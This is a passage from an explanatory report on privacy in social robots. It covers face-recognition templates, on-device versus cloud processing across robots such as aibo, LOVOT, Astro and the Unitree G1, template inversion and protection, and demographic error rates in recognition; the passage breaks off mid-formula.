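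The risk depends on how many templates the operator keeps and for how long. If a robot deletes a stranger's template moments after computing it, a later theft of the robot's files can't expose that template. But the stranger has to trust the operator to delete it, and to keep deleting templates after the next software update.

Meta's glasses show that a software update can bring face recognition to devices people already own, without new hardware. In June 2026, Wired reported that Meta had put unreleased face recognition code into the glasses' companion app, and EFF confirmed this by examining the app. Once switched on, the feature would turn each new face in view into 2,048 numbers and compare them with the faceprints in the user's database. A researcher who added a face to the database by hand found that the glasses then detected that person. Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta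 pulls facial recognition code* (2026) reported that the app was on more than 50 million phones.

More than 70 advocacy groups had demanded in April that Meta drop the plan, warning that stalkers could use it to identify strangers, according to EPIC's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* (2026). Meta removed the code within days of the Wired report and described the feature as exploratory. EFF noted that Meta would not say whether it planned to bring the feature back.

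The same could happen with a robot, and outsiders might find it harder to notice, because few people can examine the software on a hotel's robot, whereas anyone can download a phone app and inspect it. The robot may not need an update, because somebody could later run face recognition on the video it has stored. Guariglia reports that by mid-2022 San Francisco police had asked for footage from driverless cars several times, and warns that such footage could become searchable by face.

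### Ways to do without face recognition

Designers have several alternatives, each of which costs the robot some ability.

A robot can track people within a single visit by giving each visitor a temporary number, storing what they tell it under that number, and deleting everything when they leave. It can finish a conversation or lead someone to a lift, but it can't remember them next week. It may also lose track of someone who steps behind a pillar. The EFF counts face tracking as a form of face recognition that privacy laws should cover. That classification makes sense for trackers that compare face templates, but not all trackers do.

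**A badge or phone code** lets the robot identify only guests who choose to hold one up to a reader. People can forget their badges or lend them out. A badge or app that constantly transmits a signal is worse for privacy than a printed code, because it lets the robot log people who merely walk past.

Asking for a name requires no special equipment, and even someone who has lost their card can usually answer. But the robot may mishear in a noisy lobby, other people may overhear, and anybody can give a false name. A name is enough for a greeting, but the robot needs a further check, such as a PIN typed on a screen, before it shares private information.

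**Depth or thermal sensing.** A depth camera measures how far away things are instead of recording their colours. Rueben and Smart describe a system that used one to detect when an older person had fallen, without revealing who it was. Beyond the depth camera's limited range, the system had to either lose sight of the person or switch to an ordinary camera that would identify them. A coarse thermal sensor can detect a warm body nearby, even in the dark. Neither sensor gives the robot much idea of where someone is looking or whether they are smiling. A detailed enough depth camera can record the shape of a face at close range, so the resolution matters as much as the type of sensor.

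Software can blur a face, reduce it to coarse blocks or cover it up. Rueben and Smart also mention a method that replaces a face with an unrecognisable one while preserving the expression, which would let a robot respond to a smile. They describe a 1998 test of five video filters, all of which made people harder to identify without making it much harder to see what they were doing, but some viewers said they could still recognise people by the colour of their shirts. The software also has to find a face before it can hide it, so any face it misses stays visible. If the blurring happens after the image leaves the camera, the original may remain elsewhere in the system.

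Privacy may even help sell a robot. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux (2021) found that people were more willing to use a privacy-friendly robot than a less private one with the same functions.

### A robot with no sensors

The most radical design has no sensors. *Perception Is All You Need* (Kadem, 2026) proposes a cardboard robot for children that costs less than one Canadian dollar and seems to make eye contact through the hollow-face illusion. People are so used to faces that bulge outwards that they see a hollow one as bulging too, and its eyes appear to follow them as they move.

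To make each eye, the builder cuts a wedge of angle $\theta$ (in degrees) out of a card disc of radius $R$, curls the rest into a cone and places the pupil at the deepest point. The sloping side of the cone has length $R$, and its rim has radius $R(360-\theta)/360$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the depth is

$$d=R\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{360-\theta}{360}\right)^2}$$

Kadem plans to compare eyes about 15 mm and 35 mm deep. Cutting a 26-degree wedge from a disc with a radius of about 40 mm makes the shallower eye, and cutting a 186-degree wedge from another makes the deeper one.

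Kadem argues that an operator can make a robot with a camera comply with privacy rules but can't make it incapable of surveillance, because software, security and company policies can change. Only a robot with no visual sensor is physically unable to collect visual data. This is true, though hardware can also impose weaker limits. For example, if a thermal sensor is too coarse to tell faces apart, a software update can't add the missing detail.

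The cardboard robot lacks almost every other ability of a social robot. It can't tell whether a child is in the room. Kadem proposes that a parent or teacher play a recorded story through a speaker inside the robot, pausing it when the child's attention drifts and restarting it when the child looks back. Kadem has not yet tested the design with children. The illusion is weaker within about half a metre, and babies under eight months don't see it.

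The cardboard robot also would not protect every kind of privacy. Its eyes are meant to seem to follow everyone in the room, and the students put up a curtain because of Kismet's gaze. A child who wanted to be alone could at least turn the robot to face the wall.

### Which tasks need identity?

A delivery or cleaning robot needs sensors to avoid hitting people, so Kadem's design is no use for most service robots. But a robot can avoid people without knowing who they are:

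| Task | What the robot needs to know | Alternative to face recognition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving directions or cleaning a floor | Whether someone is there | Face detection or depth sensing |
| Handing over a parcel | Whether this person may take it | A single-use code |
| Continuing last week's conversation | Which record to open | A card, or a name and PIN |
| Giving a resident their medicine | Whether this is the right resident | A wristband, checked by staff |
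| Greeting a regular visitor unprompted | Who is approaching | A badge that transmits a signal |
| Finding a resident who has wandered off | Which person in view is the resident | A tag, if they are still wearing it |

Most robots in shops, streets and stations do the kinds of work in the first two rows, so a rule against identifying people would hardly restrict them. It would stop shops from using robots to look for suspected thieves, which does require identification. EFF strongly opposes this use because the photo libraries it relies on often come from unfair encounters between people of colour and the police or security staff.

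Going without face recognition is a bigger drawback in a care home than in a railway station. Residents who struggle with cards and PINs may also have trouble keeping a tag on, and a robot that could recognise their faces might find them sooner when they go missing. Staff could also ask regular visitors for their consent in advance. The case against identifying anyone is therefore much stronger for a robot in a station, although Hartzog's proposed ban would cover both places.

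### Recognising people by body, gait or phone

A robot that never analyses faces may still be able to identify people. Rueben and Smart describe a model of privacy loss that Mukesh Saini and colleagues developed for surveillance cameras. It can be written as

$$L=p\times s$$

where $p$ is the probability that someone can identify the person and $s$ is how sensitive the associated information is. Suppose that blurring faces lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.3. The privacy loss then falls by two thirds. But the model also counts clothes, gait, behaviour, location and daily schedule as clues to identity, and these can push $p$ back up. If only one resident walks down a certain corridor with a frame at seven every morning, staff who watch the video don't need to see her face.

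Software can use such clues too. According to Private Internet Access' *Putting the “face” in Facebook*, an older Facebook algorithm recognised people 83% of the time when their faces were not visible, using features such as hairstyle, clothing, body shape and pose. Facebook had a very large collection of its users' photographs, so a robot in a lobby would probably do worse. Clothes change from day to day, though body shape and gait change much more slowly.

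Whether body tracking amounts to identification depends largely on whether the robot deletes its description of a visitor's body and clothes when they leave. If it saves the description, it could use it to recognise them next time, which in effect enrols them without using their face.

Robots can also recognise returning visitors without a camera. Guariglia quotes Knightscope's claim that its robots can detect a device emitting a Wi-Fi signal from nearly 500 feet (about 150 metres) away, and record how long it stayed and how many other times it had been on the site recently. A rule that applied only to face templates would not cover these records.

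## Whether processing on the robot protects the data

People near a robot often can't tell where its pictures go. Brookings' *When robots are everywhere, what happens to the data they collect* describes airport robots that guided travellers and took their photographs. A traveller couldn't tell whether the robots kept this information on board or sent it to the cloud, or where to find a privacy policy.

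Some makers promise to process faces on the robot. This promise covers face templates and sometimes the pictures used to compute them. The robot may still upload video or a record of whom it met, and someone may steal it or break into it.

### Who can see a face at each step

Suppose Ana walks up to a hotel's robot receptionist, which has her template in its gallery. What happens next depends on the design. In the mixed design shown here, the robot computes the template and a server does the matching:

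| Step | On-device design | Cloud design | Mixed design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The camera takes a picture | Programs on the robot can see her face | Programs on the robot can see her face | Programs on the robot can see her face |
| Data leaves the robot | None | The picture crosses the hotel's network and the internet | The template crosses the hotel's network and the internet |
| A neural network computes the template | On the robot | On the server, whose owner can see the picture | On the robot |
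| Software searches the gallery | On the robot | On the server | On the server, whose owner can see the template but not the picture |
| The gallery sits in storage | Anyone who gets into the robot's files can copy it | The server's authorised staff can reach it, as can anyone who breaks in | The server's authorised staff can reach it, as can anyone who breaks in |

Cloud services normally encrypt pictures on their way to the server, so an eavesdropper on the hotel's Wi-Fi sees only scrambled data. They can also encrypt the stored gallery. Neither measure hides Ana's face from the company that runs the server, because the server must decrypt the picture before it can compute a template.

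Ring, Amazon's home camera company, runs its face recognition feature, Familiar Faces, in the cloud. Ring (2025) says it protects the data with encryption in transit and in storage, access controls and an isolated database. These safeguards limit who can reach the data, but customers have to trust Ring to apply them.

A robot that matches faces locally can still send pictures elsewhere for another purpose. If Ana asks the robot receptionist whether her coat is warm enough, the robot may send a camera frame to a language model on a remote server. The frame shows her face, and perhaps the people queuing behind her, although her template never leaves the robot. The designer could reduce the problem by having the robot crop the frame to the coat before sending it.

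### What six robots keep and what they send

Makers' documents describe several household robots fairly well. The comparison also includes PAL Robotics' tabletop TIAGo Head and the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. Outside researchers have examined the G1's transmissions.

| Robot | Where it computes templates | Where it stores them | What else may leave the robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
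| Sony aibo | Probably on the robot | On the robot, and probably in the cloud in some form | Photos, live video, patrol reports |
| GROOVE X LOVOT 3.0 | On the robot | On the robot; the company does not specify whether its backups include them | "Memories", photos, live video |
| Amazon Astro | On the robot | On the robot, with the enrolment pictures | Signals that it has seen someone, maps, live video, recorded clips |
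| SwitchBot Kata Friends | On the robot | On the robot | A text diary |
| PAL Robotics TIAGo Head | On the robot | On the robot | Conversation, if the operator uses OpenAI's servers |
| Unitree G1 | No face recognition reported | No templates reported | Battery, joint and software data |

Sony's robot dog aibo learns faces without any action from its owner. Sony does not sell it in Illinois because of the state's biometric privacy law. Sony's *Getting to know aibo* states that a cloud service stores the dog's photos and what it has learned "through watching and listening", and regularly backs up its data. What it learns by watching seems to include faces, but Sony does not explicitly mention face templates.

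*Robot dog may bury your privacy* (Cowan, 2019) quotes Sony's privacy policy as saying that data is "stored both locally on Aibo and in the cloud". The quotation follows a sentence about how aibo senses its surroundings, so it may refer to maps rather than faces. e-ChannelNews reported that Sony planned at launch to let owners restore the backup onto a new aibo, which is a stronger clue that the backup includes face data. To recognise the family, the new dog would need either their face templates or pictures from which to recompute them.

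Aibo can also look for particular people. Sony's *Having aibo take daily patrols* describes how owners register faces, mark places on a map and choose a time for the patrol. The dog takes pictures of people on its rounds, and the phone app then shows reports on what those people were doing, according to Sony's *Help Guide*. Even if aibo does all its face matching on board, the result reaches someone's phone.

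Sony handles face data differently in one of its cameras, which can prioritize registered people when it detects faces. According to Sony's *Privacy Notice*, the registered data stays in the camera and Sony does not collect it. But Sony has less reason to offer a backup for a camera, because its owner would not lose a personality or shared memories if it broke.

LOVOT, a wheeled companion robot from the Japanese company GROOVE X, raises a similar question about backups. The current model has an Nvidia Jetson Orin NX computer, which GROOVE X says enables it to recognise and remember each family member's face. *LIFE with LOVOT* (2025), the owner's manual, states that the robot backs up its "memories" and photos over the internet whenever it sleeps, but does not specify whether a memory of someone includes their face template.

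The manual does describe some careful choices. LOVOT's diary leaves out whom the robot spent time with, to protect their privacy. A switch on the robot's horn stops it from taking photos but still lets it drive around, and owners can watch live video only when photography is on. A white light shows that the robot can take pictures.

Amazon states that Astro, its household robot, stores enrolment pictures and templates on board and does all the matching there. Astro updates each template over time to improve recognition. According to Amazon Science's *The science behind visual ID*, users can delete their data from individual devices, which removes both the pictures and the templates.

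A lot of other data leaves Astro. The robot may send a signal to the cloud when it detects a person, and its app can show when Astro last saw an enrolled user. Astro also sends Amazon mapping data about the home, which contains no pictures. Owners with a Ring subscription can have Astro record video to Ring's cloud storage when it sees someone it does not recognise, and can also have it follow that person.

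Visitors can therefore fare worse than residents, even when all templates stay on the robot. If the local search finds no match for a friend who has never enrolled, the robot may send video of that friend to a remote server.

The smart-home company SwitchBot says that recognition data and photos stay on its companion robot, Kata Friends, and that the owner's phone fetches the photos over the home network. However, the robot sends a text diary of its behaviour and interactions to the cloud. Text reveals much less than video, but the diary could still show, for example, that somebody has a visitor every Tuesday.

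Other companies' policies are harder to compare because they describe other data or make less definite promises. Embodied's *Privacy policy* for the children's robot Moxie promises local processing and storage "where possible", and encryption for data that must go to the cloud. The *Privacy Policy* of SoftBank Robotics America, which sells the humanoid Pepper in the United States, lists robot identifiers and statistics on the use of features. AgiBot's *LinkSoul Platform Privacy Policy* covers a service for designing robots' behaviour, and allows the company to collect pictures and video that users upload to it. A hotel would need to ask each company where it keeps face templates.

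### What local processing removes

The largest gain from keeping face data on the robot is that there's no central database to steal. If 1,000 hotels each enrol 200 guests with a cloud service, one company holds 200,000 face templates. Thieves took fewer images, roughly 184,000, from a US border agency's contractor that held travellers' photos. If each hotel's robot stores its own guests' templates instead, someone who steals a robot gets 200. Chinese rules make storage on the device the default for face data.

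Local storage also ends routine access by the maker's staff. An engineer investigating a fault in a cloud service may be able to open customers' pictures, but with an on-device design the engineer first needs access to the robot. Some makers keep remote access. For example, GROOVE X's *LOVOT⽉額サービス利⽤規約②*, the service terms for earlier LOVOT models, allow the company to read sensor values over the internet when a customer reports a problem, though these values don't necessarily include pictures.

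Protecting the data depends more on the robot's operator when the maker has a smaller role. If a hotel keeps the face gallery, its night manager or an outside IT contractor may be able to copy it, and a small hotel is unlikely to have a security team watching for this. A large cloud company has more valuable data to steal, but it also has more people to protect it.

Data that stays on the robot can't be intercepted on a network, though an encrypted connection already prevents most eavesdropping. Encryption works properly only if the robot checks that it has reached the right server. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that software on the Unitree G1 had switched off this check for connections carrying media and for those carrying conversation and control messages.

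### Theft, updates and remote viewing

A server usually sits in a locked building, whereas a service robot may be left in a corridor overnight. Oruma, Sánchez-Gordón and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Systematic Review on Social Robots in Public Spaces* that robots in places such as shopping centres, hospitals and museums work with little or no supervision. Members of the public can touch them and could damage or steal them.

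Of the 1,469 studies Oruma and colleagues found in five databases, only 21 met their criteria. They sorted the dangers into cybersecurity, physical, social and public-space threats. Even a security assessment of Pepper, one of the best-known social robots, was done in a laboratory and didn't consider the risks of public places. The review is useful for identifying what might go wrong, but with so few studies it can't establish how often robots in public lose people's data.

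It also suggests why most social robots do much of their processing in the cloud or on nearby computers: their batteries, space and computing power are limited. A robot that keeps its face templates on board may therefore still need a permanent internet connection for other tasks, which gives attackers a possible way in.

Like theft, disposing of a robot can expose the data stored on it. Sony advises aibo owners to erase the robot's data before selling it or throwing it away, and warns that a third party could otherwise view or use their personal information. A care home that returns a rented robot faces the same problem, with many more people's faces stored on it. If the face gallery were stored in the cloud instead, the robot's new owner would not get it unless the robot could still log in to the old account.

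Remote updates let the maker keep changing what a robot does with its data. GROOVE X continuously updates LOVOT's software via the cloud, and according to Sony's guide, owners cannot return aibo to an earlier software version. An update could make a robot that stores templates locally start uploading them. The upload would be hard to notice because a gallery of a hundred templates is smaller than a typical phone photo.

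Refusing updates is risky too, because they fix security flaws. Some robots also need a connection to work. LOVOT 3.0 stops moving after 30 days offline because GROOVE X can't confirm the owner's contract, according to the company's leaflet on its charging stand, *チャージスタンドをLOVOT 3.0でご使用いただく場合* (2024). It also stops if the owner cancels the subscription, and the company then deletes its memories and backup, according to GROOVE X's *Frequently asked questions before purchase*. Aibo has a switch that turns off all networking, but Sony requires a subscription to its cloud service to raise the dog. PAL Robotics' face recognition needs no connection, so an operator could run it on an isolated network.

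**Remote viewers** can identify people without any template. Someone watching live video from a robot may recognise a person in it, or run other software on a screenshot. Aibo, LOVOT and Astro all let owners see through the robot's camera remotely.

The makers of aibo and Astro have added warnings for people in the room. The white dots in aibo's eyes turn into spinning stars during live video. Astro shows a green light and gives people nearby a chance to cancel, except when the owner has set it to Away mode or it is investigating something. These signals work for a resident who knows what they mean, but a visitor could easily mistake aibo's spinning stars for part of its personality.

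### What the Unitree G1 transmitted

The G1 study is valuable because the researchers looked at what a robot sent instead of relying on its maker's description. They recorded ten minutes of its transmissions in September 2025 and found that it reported to outside servers every 300 seconds. The security flaws they found included encryption keys that were the same on every unit and a flaw that could let someone within Bluetooth range take full control of the robot. Camera and microphone data travelled unencrypted on the local network. The researchers reported their findings to Unitree before publication.

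*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches's longer report, states that the connections began within seconds of the robot starting. One handled software updates and could also receive commands. The report places the servers the robot connected to in China's network infrastructure.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the robot as a "covert surveillance node", but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence of security flaws. The recorded messages contained battery readings, the robot's orientation, joint torque and temperature, and lists of running software. The robot also had programs that could stream sound and video, but the researchers acknowledge that their limited inspection could not confirm that it sent any.

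Their figures also leave some traffic unexplained. Each report was about 4.6 kilobytes. Sending one every 300 seconds takes an average of

$$\frac{4{,}600\times 8}{300}\approx 123\ \text{bits per second}$$

yet the paper gives a rate of about 1.03 million bits per second for the main connection, over 8,000 times as much. The higher figure might be a brief peak, or the connection may have carried other data that the researchers didn't identify. A million bits per second is enough for compressed video, so a longer recording that accounted for all the traffic would be well worth having.

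Traffic volume is a poor way to check for face templates, though, because even a 4.6-kilobyte message has room for eight dlib templates. An investigator would have to decrypt and read the messages, as these researchers did with the reports they captured.

Two of the researchers' wider claims also need caution. They rate the G1's security as much better than the industry average, but in their comparison they list it as having no secrets written into its software, which contradicts their own discovery of shared keys. They also recommend defending robots with AI security tools, a type of product that Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, develops. Neither point undermines the recorded data, but the study covers only one model and can't show what other humanoids transmit.

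### Rebuilding a face from its template

If someone steals a gallery, they may learn what the people in it look like, because software can turn a template, which is a row of numbers, back into a picture that resembles the person.

A recognition network $F$ turns a picture $x$ into a template $t=F(x)$. To reverse this, an attacker trains another network, $G$, to produce a picture from a template. One way to train it is to make

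$$\lVert F(G(t))-t\rVert^2$$

as small as possible over a large collection of faces, none of which has to be the victim's. The rebuilt picture $G(t)$ then gives nearly the same template as the original. It won't reproduce the original exactly, because the recognition network learned to ignore details such as lighting and background. $G$ has to fill these in with plausible guesses.

In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2018), Mai, Cao and colleagues tested whether faces rebuilt from templates could fool a face recognition system set to accept only 0.1% of impostors. The system accepted 95.2% of the rebuilt faces when it compared each with the photograph used to make the template, and 58.1% when it compared them with a different photograph of the same person. The lower figure better indicates whether a thief could use a template from a robot to fool an unrelated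 system, because that system would have enrolled the victim from another photograph.

Image generation has improved since then. In *Template Inversion Attack against Face Recognition Systems using 3D Face Reconstruction* (2023), Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel used a generator that models the face in three dimensions, and tested the rebuilt faces in digital form, on paper and on screens. But an acceptance rate only measures how often a recognition system accepts a rebuilt face. A face that the system accepts as Ana's may not look enough like her for her colleagues to recognise her.

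Reconstructing a face from a template hardly matters for many household robots. Astro keeps the enrolment pictures alongside the templates, and aibo and LOVOT take photos of people in the household, so a thief might not need to reconstruct a face. Reconstruction matters more when a robot deletes its pictures and keeps only templates, or when a mixed design sends templates to a server. In both cases the operator may believe that nobody can recover a face.

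### Protecting templates on a robot

Ordinary hashing, which websites use to protect passwords, doesn't work for faces. A hash is a scrambled version of the data that can't easily be reversed, and even a tiny difference in the data changes an ordinary hash completely. A user types exactly the same password each time, but two pictures of Ana give slightly different templates. The robot needs a form of protection that still lets it measure how close two templates are.

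The simplest option is to encrypt the gallery file. The file is small enough for a robot's processor to decrypt in a fraction of a second at startup, and recognition then runs at its normal speed. The ROS package that PAL's robots use saves its gallery as plain text, so anyone who removes the drive can read the file unless the operator has encrypted the drive.

A robot has to decrypt face templates to use them, so encryption protects the data much better when the robot is switched off than when it is running. The key also needs to be kept off the drive. A person could type it in at every start, but a care home will probably want its robot to restart by itself after a power cut.

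Secure hardware can hold the key in a protected part of the processor or on a separate chip, and release it only if the robot starts with software that its maker has signed. A thief who removes the drive then can't read the data on it. Someone who steals the whole robot can still switch it on, and it will load the gallery as usual, but they can't easily replace its software with a program that copies the templates. Nvidia's Jetson computers support this kind of protection, though the robot's maker has to set it up. The protection adds little time to each recognition, because the robot needs the key only when it opens the gallery.

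Processing on the robot does not protect the data from the maker, because the robot will accept updates the maker has signed. It also does not protect the data from an attacker who takes control of the recognition program while it is running, because the attacker could then read the templates from memory.

**Revocable templates** make a stolen gallery less useful. One method multiplies every template by a secret matrix $R$ that rotates it without changing its length. The similarity between two templates stays the same, because

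$$(Rp)\cdot(Re)=p^{\mathsf T}R^{\mathsf T}R\,e=p\cdot e$$

In the two-number example from earlier, Ana's stored template was (0.8, 0.6) and the camera produced (0.6, 0.8), a similarity of 0.96. If the robot's secret rotation is a quarter turn anticlockwise, the two pairs become (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48, which is still 0.96. If someone steals the rotated gallery, the operator can choose a new rotation and apply it to a clean copy of the templates.

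This protects the people in a stolen gallery better than switching to a new neural network does, because a thief who has the old network also needs $R$. For a template of 512 numbers, applying $R$ takes $512^2$, or about 262,000, multiplications per face, a tiny fraction of the work of computing the template.

However, anyone who has the secret $R$ can easily undo the rotation, so the robot must store $R$ more safely than the gallery. A thief who can match enough rotated templates to the originals can also work out $R$. Other methods discard information so that nobody can fully reverse them, but this tends to make recognition less accurate.

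The most ambitious approach is to match templates while they are encrypted. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without seeing them. Since the similarity between two templates of length 1 is only a sum of products, a server can calculate it in encrypted form:

$$\mathrm{Dec}\Big(\sum_j \mathrm{Enc}(p_j)\,\mathrm{Enc}(e_j)\Big)\approx\sum_j p_j e_j$$

Here $\mathrm{Enc}$ encrypts a number and $\mathrm{Dec}$ decrypts the result. Only the holder of the key can read the score.

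Boddeti (2018), in *Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, reported about 0.01 seconds per comparison for templates of 512 numbers, with almost no loss of accuracy. Each encrypted template took up 16 kilobytes, eight times its normal size. At that speed, searching a gallery of 100 people takes about a second. A robot receptionist could manage this if it searched once for each new visitor and then tracked their face. But the ROS package searches the gallery for every face in every frame by default. At 30 frames per second, each second of video of a single visitor would take 30 seconds to process, and a robot's processor may well be slower than the computer in the experiment. Newer methods that compare many templates at once can reduce the computation.

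Encrypted matching offers little to a robot that does all the processing itself, since the key would be on the same machine as the gallery. It is better suited to a system that splits the work between robots and a server. A hotel chain, for example, could keep one encrypted gallery on a server and the key on its robots, so that a guest who enrolled in one city would be recognised in another. The company running the server would never see a usable template, but a thief who took the key from one robot and the gallery from the server could read every guest's template.

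## How often robots mistake one person for another

Encryption can protect a robot's gallery from theft, but it doesn't stop the robot from opening the wrong person's record. Face recognition software makes two kinds of error. In a false match, it identifies a stranger as an enrolled user, Ana, and the robot greets the stranger by her name. In a missed match, it fails to connect Ana with her own template, and the robot treats her as a stranger.

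### Why a lobby is harder than a phone

To unlock, a phone verifies a face against that of a single owner, who normally looks straight at it from arm's length. If the phone fails to recognize the owner, they can try again or type a passcode, and MeriTalk quotes NIST as saying that such an error "might be merely an inconvenience". Few strangers try to unlock someone else's phone. *Face Recognition*, Grother's (2026) talk about NIST's tests, cites Apple's claim that Face ID's false match rate is about one in a million.

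A robot that greets guests by name has to search its whole gallery for every passer-by, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. Let $f$ be the false match rate for one comparison and $N$ the number of people in the gallery. A single comparison correctly rejects a stranger with probability $1-f$, so all $N$ do so with probability $(1-f)^N$. The chance that the stranger matches somebody is therefore

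$$P=1-(1-f)^N$$

which is close to $Nf$ when $Nf$ is small.

Suppose a hotel's robot has 200 enrolled guests and a false match rate of one in 10,000. The probability $P$ that it matches a stranger to at least one guest is then about 0.0198. If 1,000 strangers walk past each day, the robot greets about 20 of them as someone else. With a false match rate of one in a million, it makes this mistake about once every five days.

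The formula assumes that comparisons are independent and equally likely to produce a false match, but real errors tend to cluster. Someone who resembles an enrolled guest today will probably resemble her tomorrow, so the robot may make many of its mistakes with the same few people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* adds that some identification algorithms don't make $N$ separate comparisons. The formula doesn't apply to those algorithms, but it suits the simple gallery search that most of the robots described here seem to use.

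The formula also covers only one search per person. PAL's default is to search every frame, so at 30 frames per second the robot would make 6,000 comparisons for each second that a stranger is in view. If those 6,000 comparisons were independent, the robot would falsely match about 450 of the 1,000 strangers at least once. Successive frames are nearly identical, so the true number would be much lower, but probably above 20. Designers can reduce it by having the robot wait until several frames give the same match before it says a name.

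### What a stricter threshold costs

Raising the match threshold lowers the false match rate, but the robot then fails to recognise more of the people who enrolled. Irfan, Lyubova and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-modal Open-Set Person Identification in HRI*, measured this with a Pepper robot that met 14 people over four weeks. With the face recognition threshold at 0.3, the software identified 93.3% of enrolled people but mistook 44% of strangers for someone enrolled. At 0.6, it identified only 80.1% of enrolled people. At 0.7, it rarely mistook a stranger for an enrolled person but missed many more enrolled people.

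If 50 enrolled guests pass the hotel's robot each day, the change from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise the number it fails to greet from about 3 to 10.

Face recognition software misses far fewer matches when the photographs are good. CyberLink's *FaceMe® AI Facial Recognition Engine* lists NIST results for software that the Taiwanese company sells to robot makers and others. The software misses about 3 matches in 1,000 with visa photographs at a false match rate of one in a million, and about 30 in 1,000 with unposed photographs, even at a less strict rate of one in 100,000. A robot's pictures of people walking through a lobby are more like the unposed photographs.

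### What NIST's tests show

The best face recognition software has become very accurate. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people. Ten algorithms found it when he searched with later photographs, including a side-on one taken ten years after the portrait. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition to governments, reports that it came first in most of NIST's latest identification tests. Its errors in searches with border photographs fell by more than 40% from its 2025 entry.

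A robot may not run software this good. The face network in dlib, for example, dates from 2017. Grother warns against keeping old algorithms in use. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while ones from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily.

Even good software is reliable only within limits on pose, light, blur and resolution, which Grother calls the "capture envelope". He gives limits of 5 degrees for turning the head sideways or tilting it up or down. Outside the envelope, the software more often fails to recognise people it should and more often mistakes one person for another. Turning the head increases both errors, and very small pictures can cause the software to match two strangers. A robot should therefore ignore distant faces instead of trying to identify them, and the Moratuwa receptionist's 135 cm limit probably improves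 accuracy as well as privacy.

Robots that stay with a family for years can have trouble recognizing the children. In one of NIST's tests, a 2024 algorithm failed to recognize 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys who had enrolled in their early teens and were photographed again ten years later. It was most accurate for people who had enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. A household robot could avoid many of these errors by updating its templates as the children grow.

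### Differences by sex, age and origin

In 2019, NIST reported that most of the 189 face recognition algorithms it had tested were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. False match rates were generally higher for women, for people from East Asia and Africa, and for the old and the very young, although the differences varied greatly between algorithms.

Grother gives figures for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. NIST set one threshold for everybody, intended to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, and compared people of the same sex, age group and country of birth. The first column of figures below comes from that test, and the other two come from applying the formula to those rates.

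| Group | False match rate per comparison | Chance that a stranger matches someone in a gallery of 20 | The same with a gallery of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 | 9.5% | 63% |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 | 24% | 94% |

The calculation assumes that the stranger and everyone in the gallery belong to the same group, so these figures are close to worst cases. A mixed gallery would give lower figures for the women. But supporters of face recognition present small galleries as one of the main safeguards, and at a day centre for older Nigerian women, a gallery of 20 would give little protection with this algorithm.

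For a mixed gallery, the expected number of false matches for a stranger from group $i$ is

$$\sum_j f_{ij}\,g_j$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the false match rate between groups $i$ and $j$, and $g_j$ is the number of people from group $j$ in the gallery. Grother works through an example with two groups that never match each other. One has 20,000 people in the gallery and a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and the other has 80,000 people and a rate of 1 in 10 million. If 1,000 strangers from each group walk past, the software makes about 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger one.

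Direct tests of identification also show large gaps between demographic groups. One algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16 East Asian women but only about 1 in 1,300 Eastern European men.

Better cameras would not remove these differences. NIST reports that false match rates vary between groups even when every picture is excellent, possibly because developers trained their networks on too few faces from some groups. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for Chinese faces, which fits this explanation.

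Missed matches depend much more on the picture than false matches do. Poor lighting can leave too little detail in a dark-skinned face, and too much light can do the same to a pale one. A camera at the wrong height sees very tall or short people at an angle, and a robot with a fixed-height camera could have similar trouble with children and wheelchair users. The robot's maker can fix these problems with better lighting or a tilting camera, but reducing the differences in false matches usually takes a different algorithm or a higher threshold.

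### Tests on real robots

Robots have done much worse than NIST's best results. In the 2018 trial by Irfan and colleagues, Pepper stayed still while taking pictures, but its software found no face in 21% of them. The robot gave no warning before taking a picture, so people moved, looked sideways or covered part of their faces. Direct light and glasses also caused failures. The researchers removed pictures with several people in them, which a robot in a busy lobby couldn't do.

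In *Multi-modal Open World User Identification*, Irfan, Garcia Ortiz and colleagues (2021) reanalysed that trial and two others, one with a Pepper barista at a student campus in Paris and one with the NAO at the heart clinic in Bogotá. They compared face recognition alone with the clinic robot's method, which combines it with other clues such as height and the time of day.

| Trial | Method | Enrolled people identified | Strangers taken for someone enrolled |
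| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office, 14 people, four weeks | Face alone | 88% | 20% |
| | Combined | 93% | 53% |
| Coffee bar, 18 people, five days | Face alone | 50% | 29% |
| | Combined | 75% | 79% |
| Heart clinic, 13 people, five months | Face alone | 34% | 13% |
| | Combined | 38% | 56% |

These are small trials. The coffee bar's identification rates are based on only 12 encounters with known customers. Each participant was a stranger only until they enrolled, so the office's figures for strangers come from about 14 first meetings. A software fault also worsened the clinic's results by creating records without saving the patients' pictures. Staff enrolled some patients again, and the robot ended up with 30 records for 13 people.

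Even so, the false match rates are high for such small galleries. In the office, the gallery grew from zero to 13 people, averaging about seven. By the formula, face recognition alone would mistake 20% of strangers for one of seven people only if its false match rate were about 3% per comparison, some 300 times the rate in the hotel example. Sampling error could explain part of this gap, but hardly all. The researchers had also deliberately set a low threshold so that the robot would recognise more of its regular users.

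The combined method found more enrolled people but mistook far more strangers for them. If a stranger's face matches nobody, a suitable height and a familiar time of day can still tip the result towards an enrolled user. Irfan and colleagues accepted this because they expected the robot to meet each person about ten times. They scored each method by its loss,

$$L=\alpha(1-D)+(1-\alpha)F$$

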